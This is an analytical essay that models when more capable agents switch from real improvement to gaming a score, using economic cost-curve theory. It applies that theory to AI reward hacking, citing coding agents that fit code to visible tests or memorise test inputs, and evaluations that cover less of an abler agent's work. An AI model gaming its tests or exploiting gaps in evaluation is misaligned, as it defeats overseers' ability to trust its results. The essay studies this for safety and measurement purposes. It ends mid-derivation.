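# When does rising ability turn an agent from improving to gaming? Cost curves, crossing points and the shape of the switch

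## Two ways to raise a score, and what ability changes

An agent (a person, a firm or an AI system) whose reward depends on a score can raise that score in two ways. It can get better at what the evaluator cares about, or it can find a way to raise the score without getting better. Economists and computer scientists study this choice with models of effort allocation, in which an agent divides its effort between activities according to how much effort each requires and how much reward it brings. A more capable agent tends to find both ways easier, so an evaluator can't tell from ability alone which one the agent will use more.

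Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, start from the example of a student preparing for a standardised test. The student can spend their evenings learning the material, or spend them on heuristics that work only because of the way this particular test's questions are written. Either will raise the mark, but only learning the material leaves the student knowing more of the subject.

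A coding agent, an AI system that writes and revises software with little supervision, has the same choice when a developer gives it a specification and some tests to run. It can write a program that meets the specification, or it can fit the code to the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 such tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked features one at a time, but not a second set that combined the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests tried each kind of command separately, while a hidden test might put several into one query. Instead of writing a working compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

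Milder cases are harder to judge. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that, while repairing a date-handling library, noticed which settings the visible tests used and wrote a branch of the code to fit them. Whether that is a trick depends on whether the branch also gives the right answer under other settings.

An agent can put effort into improvement, which raises the score by raising the quality the evaluator cares about, or into gaming (also called manipulation), which raises the score without raising that quality. Gaming need not break any rule. Test-taking heuristics are allowed and copying from a neighbour is not, but both count as gaming because neither teaches the student the subject. When an AI model scores well on a test or reward signal without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking.

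### Where the models come from

The economic theory goes back to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which took up a debate at the time over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill whatever the test covered. Some teachers went further: in 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a geography teacher passing test answers to her classes. Standard theory had treated work as one kind of effort, so an employer only had to decide how strongly to reward it. When there are several tasks, pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. This effect is stronger in the paper's main case, where, apart from pay, the agent cares only about the total attention the work takes. The paper shows that a fixed wage can then work better than any bonus. It also allows for measures that respond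 to activities the employer does not want, such as manipulating accounting figures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the theory to AI, treating the designer as the employer and the evaluation signal as the pay scheme.

Computer scientists came to the problem separately, through machine learning. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagined a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, and whose parents respond by filling an attic with unread books. Their model is a game in which one side publishes a classifier and the other changes its data at a cost. Accuracy is measured against the original data, so every response is gaming by definition. Kleinberg and Raghavan, whose paper first circulated in 2018, objected that evaluators want some responses, and worked out when a scoring rule can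 produce them. Later models included both gaming and improvement. Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, separates work on robustness to gaming from work on improvement and causality. Most models of the second kind fix in advance which features count as improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops that requirement, and in its model the region where people manipulate depends on the classifier.

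### One score, two unit costs

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives about the simplest model of the problem, a special case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's. The agent takes two actions. Its true contribution equals the first action alone, but the performance measure equals the sum of both, so anyone who pays for the measure also pays for the useless second action. One of Gibbons's real cases is Sears, the American retailer, which paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

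With a little more generality, the score is

S = a·e + b·g

where e is the amount of improvement, g is the amount of gaming, and neither can be negative. The constants a and b are the points of score that one unit of each activity brings in. True quality depends on e alone. Each activity has a unit cost, which is what one unit of it takes out of the agent in hours, attention or computation: c_I(A) for improvement and c_G(A) for gaming. Here A is ability, a single number for how capable the agent is, and both costs fall as A rises. If the agent fears getting caught, or simply dislikes cheating, that belongs in c_G too.

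An agent that wants points will compare c_I/a with c_G/b, the costs of gaining one point by improving and by gaming. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) uses the inverse ratio, called "bang per buck": a feature's weight in the score divided by the cost of raising it. In the paper's linear model, if the feature with the highest ratio reflects real improvement, the evaluator can apply the true standard unchanged. The difficulty begins when a gaming feature has the highest ratio.

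Treating ability as a single number is a substantial simplification. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) give each agent two traits: a "natural action", which is the data the agent would produce if nothing depended on it, and a "gaming ability", which lowers the cost of pushing the data above that level. In their model, doubling an agent's gaming ability halves the cost of any given push. The two traits may be positively correlated, negatively correlated or unrelated. For example, a website can be highly relevant to a search even if its owners don't know how to optimise its ranking. Using a single A assumes that both traits rise together, which seems reasonable for successive generations of AI models but less so for two students picked at random.

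Even when both skills rise, they may rise at different rates. Gibbs, in a discussion paper on learning at work, concludes that faster learning tends to reduce an employee's scope for manipulating a performance measure, but may increase it when learning varies a lot between tasks.

The effect of ability on the agent's choice is a question of comparative statics, the economist's term for how the best choice changes when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. This analysis compares agents of different ability, each already making the choice that is best for itself. It does not cover how an agent discovers exploits or how long that takes.

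The running example uses a = b = 1, c_I = A^(-1/2) and c_G = 4/A. These formulas make the arithmetic easy and do not come from data.

| Ability (A) | Unit cost of improvement (c_I) | Unit cost of gaming (c_G) | Cheaper route to a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | improvement |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | improvement |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | equal |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | gaming |

If the costs are measured in hours, the weakest student needs one hour of study to gain a mark, or four hours of practice at test tricks. The strongest needs seven and a half minutes of study, or less than four minutes of tricks. Every fourfold rise in ability halves the time improvement takes and quarters the time gaming takes, so gaming takes four times as long as improvement for the weakest student but half as long for the strongest. The two times are equal when A^(-1/2) = 4/A, that is, when the square root of A is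 4, so the crossing point is A* = 16.

The evaluator has some influence over the crossing point. Suppose the scoring rule gives two points for each unit of gaming (b = 2). Each point gained by gaming then costs 2/A, and the crossing moves down to A = 4, although neither activity has become easier.

If both costs fell by the same proportion, the ratio between them would not change, so there would be no crossing. The effect would be more like giving the agent a larger supply of effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan give their agent a fixed budget of effort, but they note that a constant cost per unit of effort is in a sense equivalent, because for every such cost some budget leads to the same behaviour.

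### What the crossing leaves open

The table doesn't show how effort changes with each additional unit of an activity, so it predicts honest work below 16 and gaming above only if the hundredth unit takes the agent as much effort as the first. Tricks often run out, though. A student may pick up a few with almost no effort and find that the next ones take real work. A weak student might then use the easy tricks, while a strong student might exhaust them and go back to the textbook.

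Uncertainty can also lead agents to improve even when manipulation costs less. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people facing a cutoff who choose between improving and manipulating, neither of which is sure to get them past it. When improvement costs only moderately more than manipulation, some still choose it because it tends to help more, while those closer to the cutoff manipulate. Everyone who acts at all chooses manipulation only when improvement costs much more.

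So agents can behave quite differently around a crossing, depending on how unit costs change with effort. Suppose an agent needs a certain score and wants to reach it at the lowest total cost. If both unit costs are constant, an agent just below A = 16 only improves and an agent just above it only games. This discontinuous change in effort is a jump. Suppose instead that improvement's unit cost stays constant, but the first unit of gaming costs c_G and each later unit costs slightly more. There is still no gaming below 16, but above it gaming grows continuously from zero, and the ability where it starts is an onset. If the first small amount of each activity costs almost nothing and the unit cost rises from there, the agent always does some of both. In this gradual mix, the proportions change smoothly with ability, with no distinct change at the crossing point. An optimum with no effort in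 one of the two activities, as on either side of the jump or below the onset, is a corner solution.

The difference matters to anyone who tests weaker agents to learn about stronger ones. In a gradual mix, weaker agents already do some gaming, so testers can track how it grows with ability. With an onset, tests below the threshold show no gaming, but the first agents past it game only a little. With a jump, there is no stage of slight gaming. Wang and Huang conjecture that AI systems have an onset, where a system puts no resources into degrading the evaluation itself below some critical capability and a positive amount above it. They call this a conjecture because their argument depends on a monotonicity condition that they have not verified in general.

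Saying that an abler agent "games more" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the amount of gaming or to its share of effort. Suppose a weak agent does 10 units of improvement (e) and 5 of gaming (g), and a stronger one does 40 and 10. The amount of gaming has doubled, but its share of effort, g/(e + g), has fallen from a third to a fifth. Auditors would disagree about whether things are getting worse, depending on whether they count exploits or look at proportions, but true quality has risen because it depends only on e. Quality can also fall as ability rises, for example if an agent that needs only 15 points goes from 10 units of improvement and 5 of gaming to 5 and 10. Wang and Huang call a range of capability where this happens a "capability trap", and conjecture that one may lie just past their threshold.

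Published measures of reward hacking differ in which of these quantities they track. Zhao and colleagues subtract an agent's pass rate on the hidden tests from its pass rate on the visible ones. If the hidden tests responded only to improvement, the difference would equal b·g, the amount of gaming in points of score. But an honest attempt with a bug can also produce a gap, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns against treating every such failure as hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried hidden tests alongside an AI judge and a check for edited test files. The judge did very well on unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

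*Countdown-Code* also uses a monitor to check the code for hard-coded answers or values copied from the visible tests. The paper reports confirmed cheating as a fraction of the solutions that passed the visible tests, which is closer to a share than to an amount. It uses this denominator to account for weak models. If all attempts counted, a model that failed every visible test would have a hacking rate of zero, and its incapacity would look like honesty in a comparison across abilities.

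## Which cost falls faster: the condition for a crossing

In the running example, gaming starts out four times as expensive as improvement and becomes the cheaper route because its cost falls faster as ability rises. To find out when this happens in general, write the two unit costs as

c_I = A^(-m) and c_G = k·A^(-n)

The exponents m and n are cost elasticities. When ability rises by one percent, the unit cost of improvement falls by about m percent and the unit cost of gaming by about n percent. For an agent of ability 1, a unit of improvement costs 1 and a unit of gaming costs k. The running example uses m = 0.5, n = 1 and k = 4.

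Gaming is the cheaper source of score when c_G/b is less than c_I/a, that is, when k·A^(-n)/b is less than A^(-m)/a. Multiplying both sides by a·A^n turns this into

A^(n-m) > k·a/b

At the crossing point the two sides are equal, so

A* = (k·a/b)^(1/(n-m))

With the running numbers this is 4 squared, or 16.

When n equals m, ability cancels out of the comparison and there is no crossing.

When n is above m, the cost of gaming falls relative to the cost of improving as ability rises, so an agent switches from improving to gaming at A*. When m is above n, it switches from gaming to improving. Suppose c_I = 1/A and c_G = 0.25·A^(-1/2). The crossing point is again 16, but now the weak students prefer tricks. For a student of ability 1, gaining a mark through test tricks costs a quarter as much as gaining it by studying, perhaps because the student can't follow the textbook. At ability 64, studying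 costs half as much as tricks.

The crossing may also lie outside the ability range of existing agents. If gaming already has the lower cost for the weakest agent and n is above m, it has the lower cost for every agent, so there is no honest stage to observe. The formula locates the switch but does not show how abrupt it is.

### Why the crossing point is hard to forecast

On a graph with logarithmic scales, both costs are straight lines that slope downwards with steepness m and n. They cross exactly once unless they are parallel. If they are nearly parallel, a small upward shift in one line moves the crossing a long way. Doubling k multiplies A* by 2^(1/(n-m)), which is 4 when n-m is 0.5 and 1,024 when n-m is 0.1.

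| n − m | A* if k = 4 | A* if k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |

The table takes a = b. Forecasting A* from weaker agents requires estimates of the elasticities m and n as well as k. Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for m and 0.6 for n, and each could be off by up to 0.05. Then n − m could be anything from 0 to 0.2. With k = 4, the crossing might come at 1,024, at about a million, or never.

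The size of these numbers depends partly on the ability scale, which has no natural unit. Squaring everyone's ability score would halve both elasticities and square A*, although no agent would behave differently. The factor by which the cost of improvement must fall before gaming overtakes improvement does not depend on the scale. That factor is 4 in the running example and would be 1,024 if n were 0.6 instead of 1, so the forecast is fragile on any scale.

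### Costs that ability does not remove

The formulas so far let both costs fall towards zero. In practice some part of a cost may not depend on ability at all. Suppose the evaluator catches some of the gaming and punishes it, which adds an expected penalty f to each unit:

c_G = 4/A + f

Gaming now has a lower cost than improving when 4/A + f < 1/√A. If u = 1/√A, this becomes 4u² − u + f < 0, which holds when u lies between the two values (1 ± √(1 − 16f))/8. For f = 0.05, these values are about 0.069 and 0.181, so gaming has the lower cost only when A is between about 31 and 209.

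| Ability (A) | Cost of improvement | Cost of gaming with f = 0.05 | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.30 | improvement |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 | gaming |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.06 | improvement |

For a very able agent, the trick takes almost no effort but the penalty remains, while the cost of honest work keeps falling. Testing only agents of ability 20 and 300 would show that improvement costs less than gaming for both, and would miss the range between them where gaming costs less. Without a penalty, gaming saves at most 0.0625 per unit, at A = 64, so any penalty above 0.0625 outweighs the saving at every ability and eliminates that range.

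This result holds only if the expected penalty stays the same as agents become abler. If abler agents are better at avoiding detection, the penalty falls too. Suppose the expected penalty is f = 0.5/A, which is still 0.05 for an agent of ability 10. The cost of gaming is then 4.5/A, and the penalty only moves the crossing from 16 to about 20. Wang and Huang make a related assumption in their conjecture about a capability threshold. They assume that as an agent grows more capable, an evaluation covers the same share of its work or less, because abler agents produce longer and more intricate outputs. They call this assumption plausible but not undeniable.

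A floor under the cost of improvement has the opposite effect. Honest work often needs time, data or experiments that cleverness can't replace. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a drug prevents relapse within a year has to wait a year, but could make up a result immediately. If we add 0.01 to the cost of improvement in the case above where able students preferred to study, so that c_I = 1/A + 0.01, improvement costs less than gaming only for A between 25 and 400. Above 400, gaming costs less again, even though m is greater than n.

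If the costs of both activities have floors, an extremely able agent's costs are close to them, and the elasticities hardly matter. The evaluator would then want to know how much unavoidable time and money honest work takes, and how large a penalty a gaming agent should expect. A one-off cost of finding an exploit differs from these because the agent incurs it only once, however much it games afterwards.

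### Careers and the most able people

Economists have studied a similar choice between productive and unproductive careers. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, compared entrepreneurship with rent seeking, which means making money by taking a share of existing wealth, for example through bribes. Each person in their model has a single ability A. A worker earns w·A, where w is the wage. An entrepreneur who hires workers with a combined ability of H earns

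s·A·F(H) − w·H

Here s is the general level of technology, and F describes how output grows with firm size, with each extra worker adding less than the last. For a firm of a given size, doubling the entrepreneur's ability doubles revenue and leaves the wage bill unchanged, so profit more than doubles. A more able entrepreneur will also want a larger firm, and how much this adds to profit depends on how fast the returns to size diminish. If F(H) is H^0.5, profit at the most profitable size is proportional to A², but if F(H) is H^0.75, it is proportional to A⁴.

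Rent seekers take a fraction T of the entrepreneurs' profits and divide it in proportion to A·G(H), where G is the rent-seeking counterpart of F. If F is more elastic than G, meaning that output responds more strongly to the number of workers, the ablest people become entrepreneurs, the next group become rent seekers and the least able become workers. If G is more elastic, the ablest become rent seekers and the next group become entrepreneurs. Growth is then lower, because the ability of the best entrepreneur determines how fast technology advances.

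The fraction T affects how many people seek rents but not what the ablest person does, because that person gains most from being in their sector and is the last to leave it. T is therefore rather like k in the crossing formula, which moves the threshold without reversing the direction of the switch. The direction depends on which activity's rewards grow faster with ability.

In this model, a given increase in ability helps equally in both careers when the size of the operation is fixed, so the difference comes from scale. By the same reasoning, an exploit that works on a thousand tasks could attract able agents more than one that works once, even if both take the same skill to find. One limitation is that the model holds F and G fixed. Acemoglu (1993), in *Reward structures and the allocation of talent*, lets rent seeking lower the rewards to production, so a society can become stuck with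 a lot of rent seeking.

Murphy and colleagues used college enrolments from 1970 to look for the effect on economic growth. The share of students in law represented rent seeking, and the share in engineering represented entrepreneurship. Across 91 countries, controlling only for income in 1960, an extra ten percentage points of students in engineering was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year between 1970 and 1985. An extra ten points in law was associated with 0.3 points less growth per year, but this was not statistically significant. Both estimates were roughly twice as large in the 55 countries with larger student populations.

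The results weakened when the authors also controlled for investment, primary schooling, government consumption and political upheaval. In the full sample, neither subject then had a significant effect, and the estimate for engineering turned slightly negative. Among the 55 countries, law had a significant negative effect, and the positive effect of engineering was nearly significant. Countries with many engineering students also tended to invest more and send more children to school. The authors say they do not know what ultimately caused these relationships.

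Enrolments have a more basic weakness as evidence of who switches as ability rises, because they count students without measuring their ability. A study could find that law students slow an economy down without showing whether the ablest people had chosen law, or whether rewards in law rose faster with ability.

Later work on finance does measure individual talent. Célérier and Vallée (2015), in *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, ranked French engineering schools by how selective their entrance exams were. Graduating from a school one step higher raised pay by 6.5% in finance and by 2% elsewhere. This is close to the comparison the theory needs, although Célérier and Vallée leave aside whether finance as a whole extracts rents from the economy.

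By contrast, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, used Swedish military aptitude tests and found that the talent of finance workers did not improve between 1990 and 2014. Yet average pay in Swedish finance rose from 110% of the private-sector average in the mid-1980s to 170% in 2014. The premium grew no faster for the more talented, and even secretaries and doorkeepers in finance received it. That looks more like a general rise in pay than a steeper reward for ability, so the lack of an inflow of talent isn't strong evidence against Murphy and colleagues. It does suggest that high pay in a sector is a poor guide to where the most able people are going.

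### Gaming ability as a separate trait

A single measure of ability cannot describe an agent who is good at gaming and bad at everything else. Frankel and Kartik give each agent a natural action and a separate gaming ability, and they assume that the natural action does not affect how much the agent inflates its data. The amount of inflation depends on gaming ability, how easy the data are to manipulate and how much weight the evaluator gives them. Two websites with equally skilled search optimisers will inflate their rankings data equally, even if only one is relevant to the search.

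The crossing formula can be adapted by giving the agent one ability for improvement, A_I, and another for gaming, A_G. Gaming is then cheaper when

A_G^n > (k·a/b)·A_I^m

With the running numbers, gaming is cheaper when A_G exceeds 4√A_I. An agent with A_I = 64 and A_G = 16 still finds improvement cheaper, though a single score of 64 would have placed it well above the crossing point. If A_I is only 4 and A_G is still 16, gaming is cheaper, even though the agent is weak at the real task. The switch therefore happens at a boundary line rather than a single threshold, and an agent that becomes more capable may move towards the line, away from it or along it.

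How much this matters depends on how the two traits are correlated. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation among students, because family wealth pays for both good schooling and test preparation. They find a negative correlation plausible among online sellers, since less scrupulous sellers may both buy fake reviews and skimp on the product. In their slides on the model, gaming ability includes skill at manipulation, private gain from a better result, and willingness to cheat, which can change while an agent's skills stay the same.

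If gaming ability is unrelated to what the evaluator wants to know, stronger incentives should make scores less useful. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that higher stakes make behaviour reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) tests this in Brazil, where federal universities adopted an existing school-quality exam for admissions. The universities switched in different years, so the researchers could compare similar students who sat the same exam with much or little at stake.

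Higher stakes widened the score gap between private and public school students by about 10%, with especially large gains at private schools that taught to the test. Yet the correlation between scores and later success at college rose by roughly 10–30%. Private school students had improved across a wide range of skills, and most in those that tended to better predict college results. Some of what critics would call gaming was therefore either real learning or a sign of the capacity to learn. This makes a single ability number more defensible for exams, but also makes e harder to distinguish from g.

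### Which elasticity should be larger for AI systems?

Experiments on AI models mostly report how often a model games, so we can infer m and n only indirectly. There are still reasons to expect one or the other to be larger.

An agent usually has to understand something about an evaluator to exploit it, and very weak models may understand too little. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used direct questions to score how well language models had worked out an evaluator's weaknesses. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 and had a hacking rate of only 0.08. Models with 7–8 billion parameters, from three different families, scored between 0.60 and 0.82. These results are consistent with the cost of gaming falling steeply over that range of sizes, though it could level off among larger models.

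Developers also tend to give more capable models harder work. The elasticity m describes a fixed task, and if tasks become harder as fast as models improve, honest work on a typical task takes no less effort than before. A shortcut such as editing a test file may take no more effort on a hard task than on an easy one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five models in text games with built-in opportunities to cheat, hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games.

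More capable agents often get more tools, and Wang and Huang argue that checking cannot keep up. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and a developer has to check how the tools in many of those pairs work together. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the evaluation covers a shrinking share of what the agent does, and the agent can cut corners unnoticed in more places.

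A trick that is already easy can't get much easier. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, both weak and strong coding models came close to full marks on the visible tests. The strong ones did much better on the hidden tests, so the gap between the two scores shrank as general ability rose, although it never reached zero. Their explanation is that stronger models are better at working out the intent behind the specification and rely less on code that fits one feature at a time. We would expect the gap to shrink if ability lowered the cost of improvement more than the cost of gaming. But stronger models also make fewer honest mistakes, which would shrink the gap too.

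Gabor and colleagues likewise found less hacking among the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models, but they could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. If it had, both arguments could be right, because the more capable model would be more honest on any fixed task while developers would keep supplying new tasks that were hard to do honestly.

Training complicates these comparisons because it can change a model's willingness to game separately from its skill. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which had extra training to follow users' requests, understood the evaluator best of the 7–8 billion parameter models compared, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with additional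 reinforcement learning (training by reward). The survey draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from hacking rates across models. These results fit an account with Frankel and Kartik's two traits better than one with a single A.

One way to hold training fixed is to let the same model think for longer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) did this and found that more reasoning slightly raised the rate of exploits overall, but that for every model it lowered the rate in at least one environment. If extra reasoning acts roughly like extra ability, n may be above m on some tasks and below it on others for the same model, and an evaluator would need a separate crossing point for each kind of task.

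## Constant, rising and shared effort costs: what makes the change sharp or gradual

How abruptly an agent switches at the crossing point depends on how the cost of each activity changes as the agent does more of it.

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) works this out for a person whose score is a known amount short of a cutoff and who wants to close the gap at the lowest cost. The score depends on several features that the person can change. One unit of work on feature f adds h_f points (the feature's contribution), and e_f units cost c_f·e_f^p. The total cost is the p-th root of the sum of these costs, but taking the root doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost.

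The exponent p sets the curvature of the cost curve. If p = 1, the tenth unit of work costs as much as the first. If p = 2, doubling the work quadruples the total cost.

### One activity or all of them

With p = 1, each unit of cost put into feature f adds h_f/c_f points. No split across features can average more points per unit of cost than the best of these ratios, so the lowest-cost plan changes only the feature with the best ratio, unless two features tie for it. The linear model of Ahmadi and colleagues follows the same rule because it also gives every feature a constant unit cost.

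With p above 1, the cost of one more unit of work on feature f is p·c_f·e_f^(p−1), which starts at zero and rises. Dividing by h_f gives the cost of one more point from that feature. If this cost were higher for one feature than for another, the person could save by moving a little work from the first to the second. In the cheapest plan it must therefore be the same for all features, which means that

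e_f is proportional to (h_f/c_f)^(1/(p−1))

Every feature that contributes to the score gets some work, since the first small amount costs almost nothing.

In the paper's health example, a patient wants a better heart disease risk score, which depends only on blood pressure. Treating blood pressure directly contributes 1 point per unit. Drinking less contributes 0.62, a better diet 0.84, exercise 0.82 and not smoking 0.86, because each of these also lowers blood pressure. All five have the same effort cost. If p = 1, the patient only treats blood pressure directly. If p = 2, the patient works on each feature in proportion to its contribution, so about three quarters of the work goes into lifestyle changes.

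The contributions reflect how much surveyed medical experts agreed that one factor causes another, not measured effects. Treatment also isn't gaming, since it does reduce the risk. Efthymiou and colleagues only assume that the doctor would prefer a change of lifestyle. Their mathematics applies equally to any division of activities into wanted and unwanted.

### How steep the change is

With two activities, improvement and gaming, the rule gives

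g/e = (b·c_I / (a·c_G))^(1/(p−1))

Here c_I and c_G are the costs of the first full unit of each activity. Substituting c_I = A^(−m) and c_G = k·A^(−n), and using the formula for A* from the previous section, turns this into

g/e = (A/A*)^((n−m)/(p−1))

The agent puts equal effort into improving and gaming at A*. Gaming's share of effort, g/(e + g), follows an S-curve in the logarithm of ability, with steepness (n−m)/(p−1). The curve is steeper when the gap between the elasticities, n−m, is larger or the curvature, p, is closer to 1.

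For gaming's share to rise from 10% to 90%, g/e has to rise from 1/9 to 9. That is an 81-fold increase, so ability has to grow by a factor of 81^((p−1)/(n−m)). In the running example, n − m is 0.5 and A* is 16.

| Curvature (p) | Steepness | Ability at 10% gaming | Ability at 90% gaming | Increase in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1,296 | 6,561-fold |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 144 | 81-fold |
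| 1.1 | 5 | 10.3 | 24.8 | 2.4-fold |
| 1.01 | 50 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 1.09-fold |

Every row is technically a gradual mix, because both efforts are positive at every ability. But for p = 1.1, an agent of ability 1 puts only about a millionth of its effort into gaming, which no realistic test would detect. It is therefore more useful for a tester to know how steep the change is than whether it is formally a jump or a gradual mix.

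A curve shallow enough to observe makes A* much easier to forecast. The logarithm of g/e rises in a straight line with the logarithm of ability, so measurements at two abilities are enough to extend the line. For p = 2, g/e is 0.25 at A = 1 and 0.5 at A = 4. It doubles with every fourfold increase in ability, so it will reach 1 at A = 16. The tester doesn't need separate estimates of m, n or k, but must measure both kinds of effort and assume that the steepness stays the same at higher abilities.

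The steepness also depends on how ability reduces costs. The formula assumes that ability scales down the cost of any given amount of work. If an abler student instead needs fewer hours per mark, and each activity becomes more tiring with the hours spent on it, the steepness is p·(n−m)/(p−1). At p = 2, the rise from 10% to 90% then takes an 81-fold increase in ability, compared with 6,561-fold under the original assumption. Near p = 1 the two assumptions give similar results (2.2-fold compared with 2.4-fold at p = 1.1).

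### When the first unit has a real cost

How sudden an onset is depends on how quickly the good tricks run out. Keep improvement's unit cost constant, and let the cost of an extra unit of gaming start at c_G and rise in proportion to 1 + d·g, so that a larger d means the tricks run out sooner. An agent that needs a score of S games until the next trick costs as much as honest work. In the running example this gives

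g = (√A/4 − 1)/d

once A is above 16, and no gaming below it. With S = 10 and d = 0.1, the agent games 2.5 units at A = 25 and 5 units at A = 36, and gets the whole score by gaming from A = 64. In general gaming takes over completely at 16·(1 + d·S)². If d is only 0.001, this happens at about 16.3, and the onset is nearly a jump. An exploit that works equally well on every task would have a d close to zero. A set of tricks that each work once would have a larger one.

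Wang and Huang make a similar distinction in terms of returns. In their model, an AI agent divides its resources among many dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns. The agent works on every dimension if the first small amount of effort on each has an unlimited return, but it may abandon some dimensions entirely if that return is limited. To argue that tampering with the evaluation has an onset, they combine the two cases, giving productive work an unlimited initial return and tampering a limited one, so an agent with few resources does no tampering.

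### What happens to true quality

Whether quality falls as gaming's share grows depends on how much score the agent wants.

Suppose first that the agent needs a fixed score and gains nothing from exceeding it. With p = 2 in the running example, improvement supplies a fraction 4/(4 + √A) of the required score. As gaming takes less effort, it replaces improvement point for point. An agent of ability 1 earns 80% of the score through improvement, and an agent of ability 64 earns 33%.

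Now suppose that each extra point earns a reward of 1, and that the costs are separate quadratics, c_I·e²/2 and c_G·g²/2. The agent increases each activity until one more unit would cost 1. That gives e = 1/c_I = √A and g = 1/c_G = A/4. Lowering c_G doesn't change e, because the agent doesn't need to choose between gaming and improving.

| Ability (A) | Gaming's share of effort | Improvement as a percentage of a fixed required score | Improvement when every point pays |
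|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 2 |
| 16 | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 64 | 67% | 33% | 8 |

The share of gaming is the same in both cases at every ability level. Across the table, quality falls by more than half in one case and rises eightfold in the other. A coding task that ends once all the tests pass is closer to the fixed case, and a leaderboard with no maximum score is closer to the open-ended one.

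The open-ended case needs p above 1. With constant unit costs and a reward for every point, an agent would either do nothing or keep increasing its effort forever, unless something else limited the total.

### Efforts that compete for attention

Separate costs are a strong assumption, because an hour spent on test tricks usually leaves the student an hour less for the textbook, or at least more tired. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this competition by how doing more of one activity changes the marginal cost of the other, meaning the cost of one more unit of it. The activities are substitutes if that marginal cost rises and complements if it falls. In their main case, where cost depends only on total attention, the activities are perfect substitutes.

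An agent with a rising cost of total effort still puts all its effort into one activity. Suppose e units of improvement and g units of gaming take H = c_I·e + c_G·g hours, and the cost is H²/2. The last hour is more tiring than the first, but equally tiring whichever activity fills it, so the agent spends every hour on the activity that brings more points per hour. In the running example, with a reward of 1 per point, it does A units of improvement below the crossing point and A²/16 units of gaming above it. At the crossing point, A = 16, improvement drops from 16 units to zero and gaming jumps from zero to 16.

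The score is 16 just before and just after this jump, and then rises faster than it did earlier. An evaluator who watched only the score would see improvement, with no dip when the agent stopped doing honest work.

Some people again do both activities when each further hour spent on either one brings in less. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, combine such diminishing returns with a cost of total effort. Creative effort depends on a person's own expertise, while "mechanistic" effort, such as writing standard code or trying out settings by brute force, depends on how good the available AI is. When nobody is competing for prizes, the least expert people do only mechanistic work, the most expert do only creative work, and those in between do both.

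Suppose x hours of creative work earn θ·ln(1 + x) points, where θ is expertise, and y hours of mechanistic work earn γ·ln(1 + y) points, where γ is the capability of the AI. Each point is worth 1, and the effort cost is half the square of total hours. With γ = 2, people with θ below 1 do only mechanistic work, and people with θ above 6 do only creative work. If γ rises to 6, these thresholds rise to 2 and 42. Qiu and colleagues prove that better AI raises both thresholds in their general model. Expertise and AI capability therefore have opposite effects, so a person who gains both could shift toward either kind of work.

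Mechanistic work is not the same as gaming, since standard code can be good code. The paper uses the term "manipulation" only when competition makes people do more mechanistic work without doing more creative work. In its model, the least expert people respond this way and the most expert do not.

Qiu and colleagues had a language model count creative and mechanistic techniques in about 1,500 scripts from 28 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Contestants with a higher coding rank used roughly 50% more creative techniques, but about as many mechanistic ones. That fits a mix of the two better than complete specialisation, although group averages could hide individuals who specialise. The competitions ran between 2010 and 2021, before contestants had ChatGPT, so they don't show whether better AI moves the thresholds. The rank is also a rough measure of expertise, because Kaggle bases it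 on how popular a person's published code is.

### A steep but continuous fall

Between separate costs and a single pool of attention lies partial interference. Take the separate quadratic costs from before and add a term that grows with both efforts:

cost = c_I·e²/2 + c_G·g²/2 + 0.2·e·g

Each unit of gaming now adds 0.2 to the marginal cost of improvement, and each unit of improvement adds 0.2 to the marginal cost of gaming. The reward is still 1 per point, so the agent stops when c_I·e + 0.2·g = 1 and c_G·g + 0.2·e = 1. Solving the two equations gives

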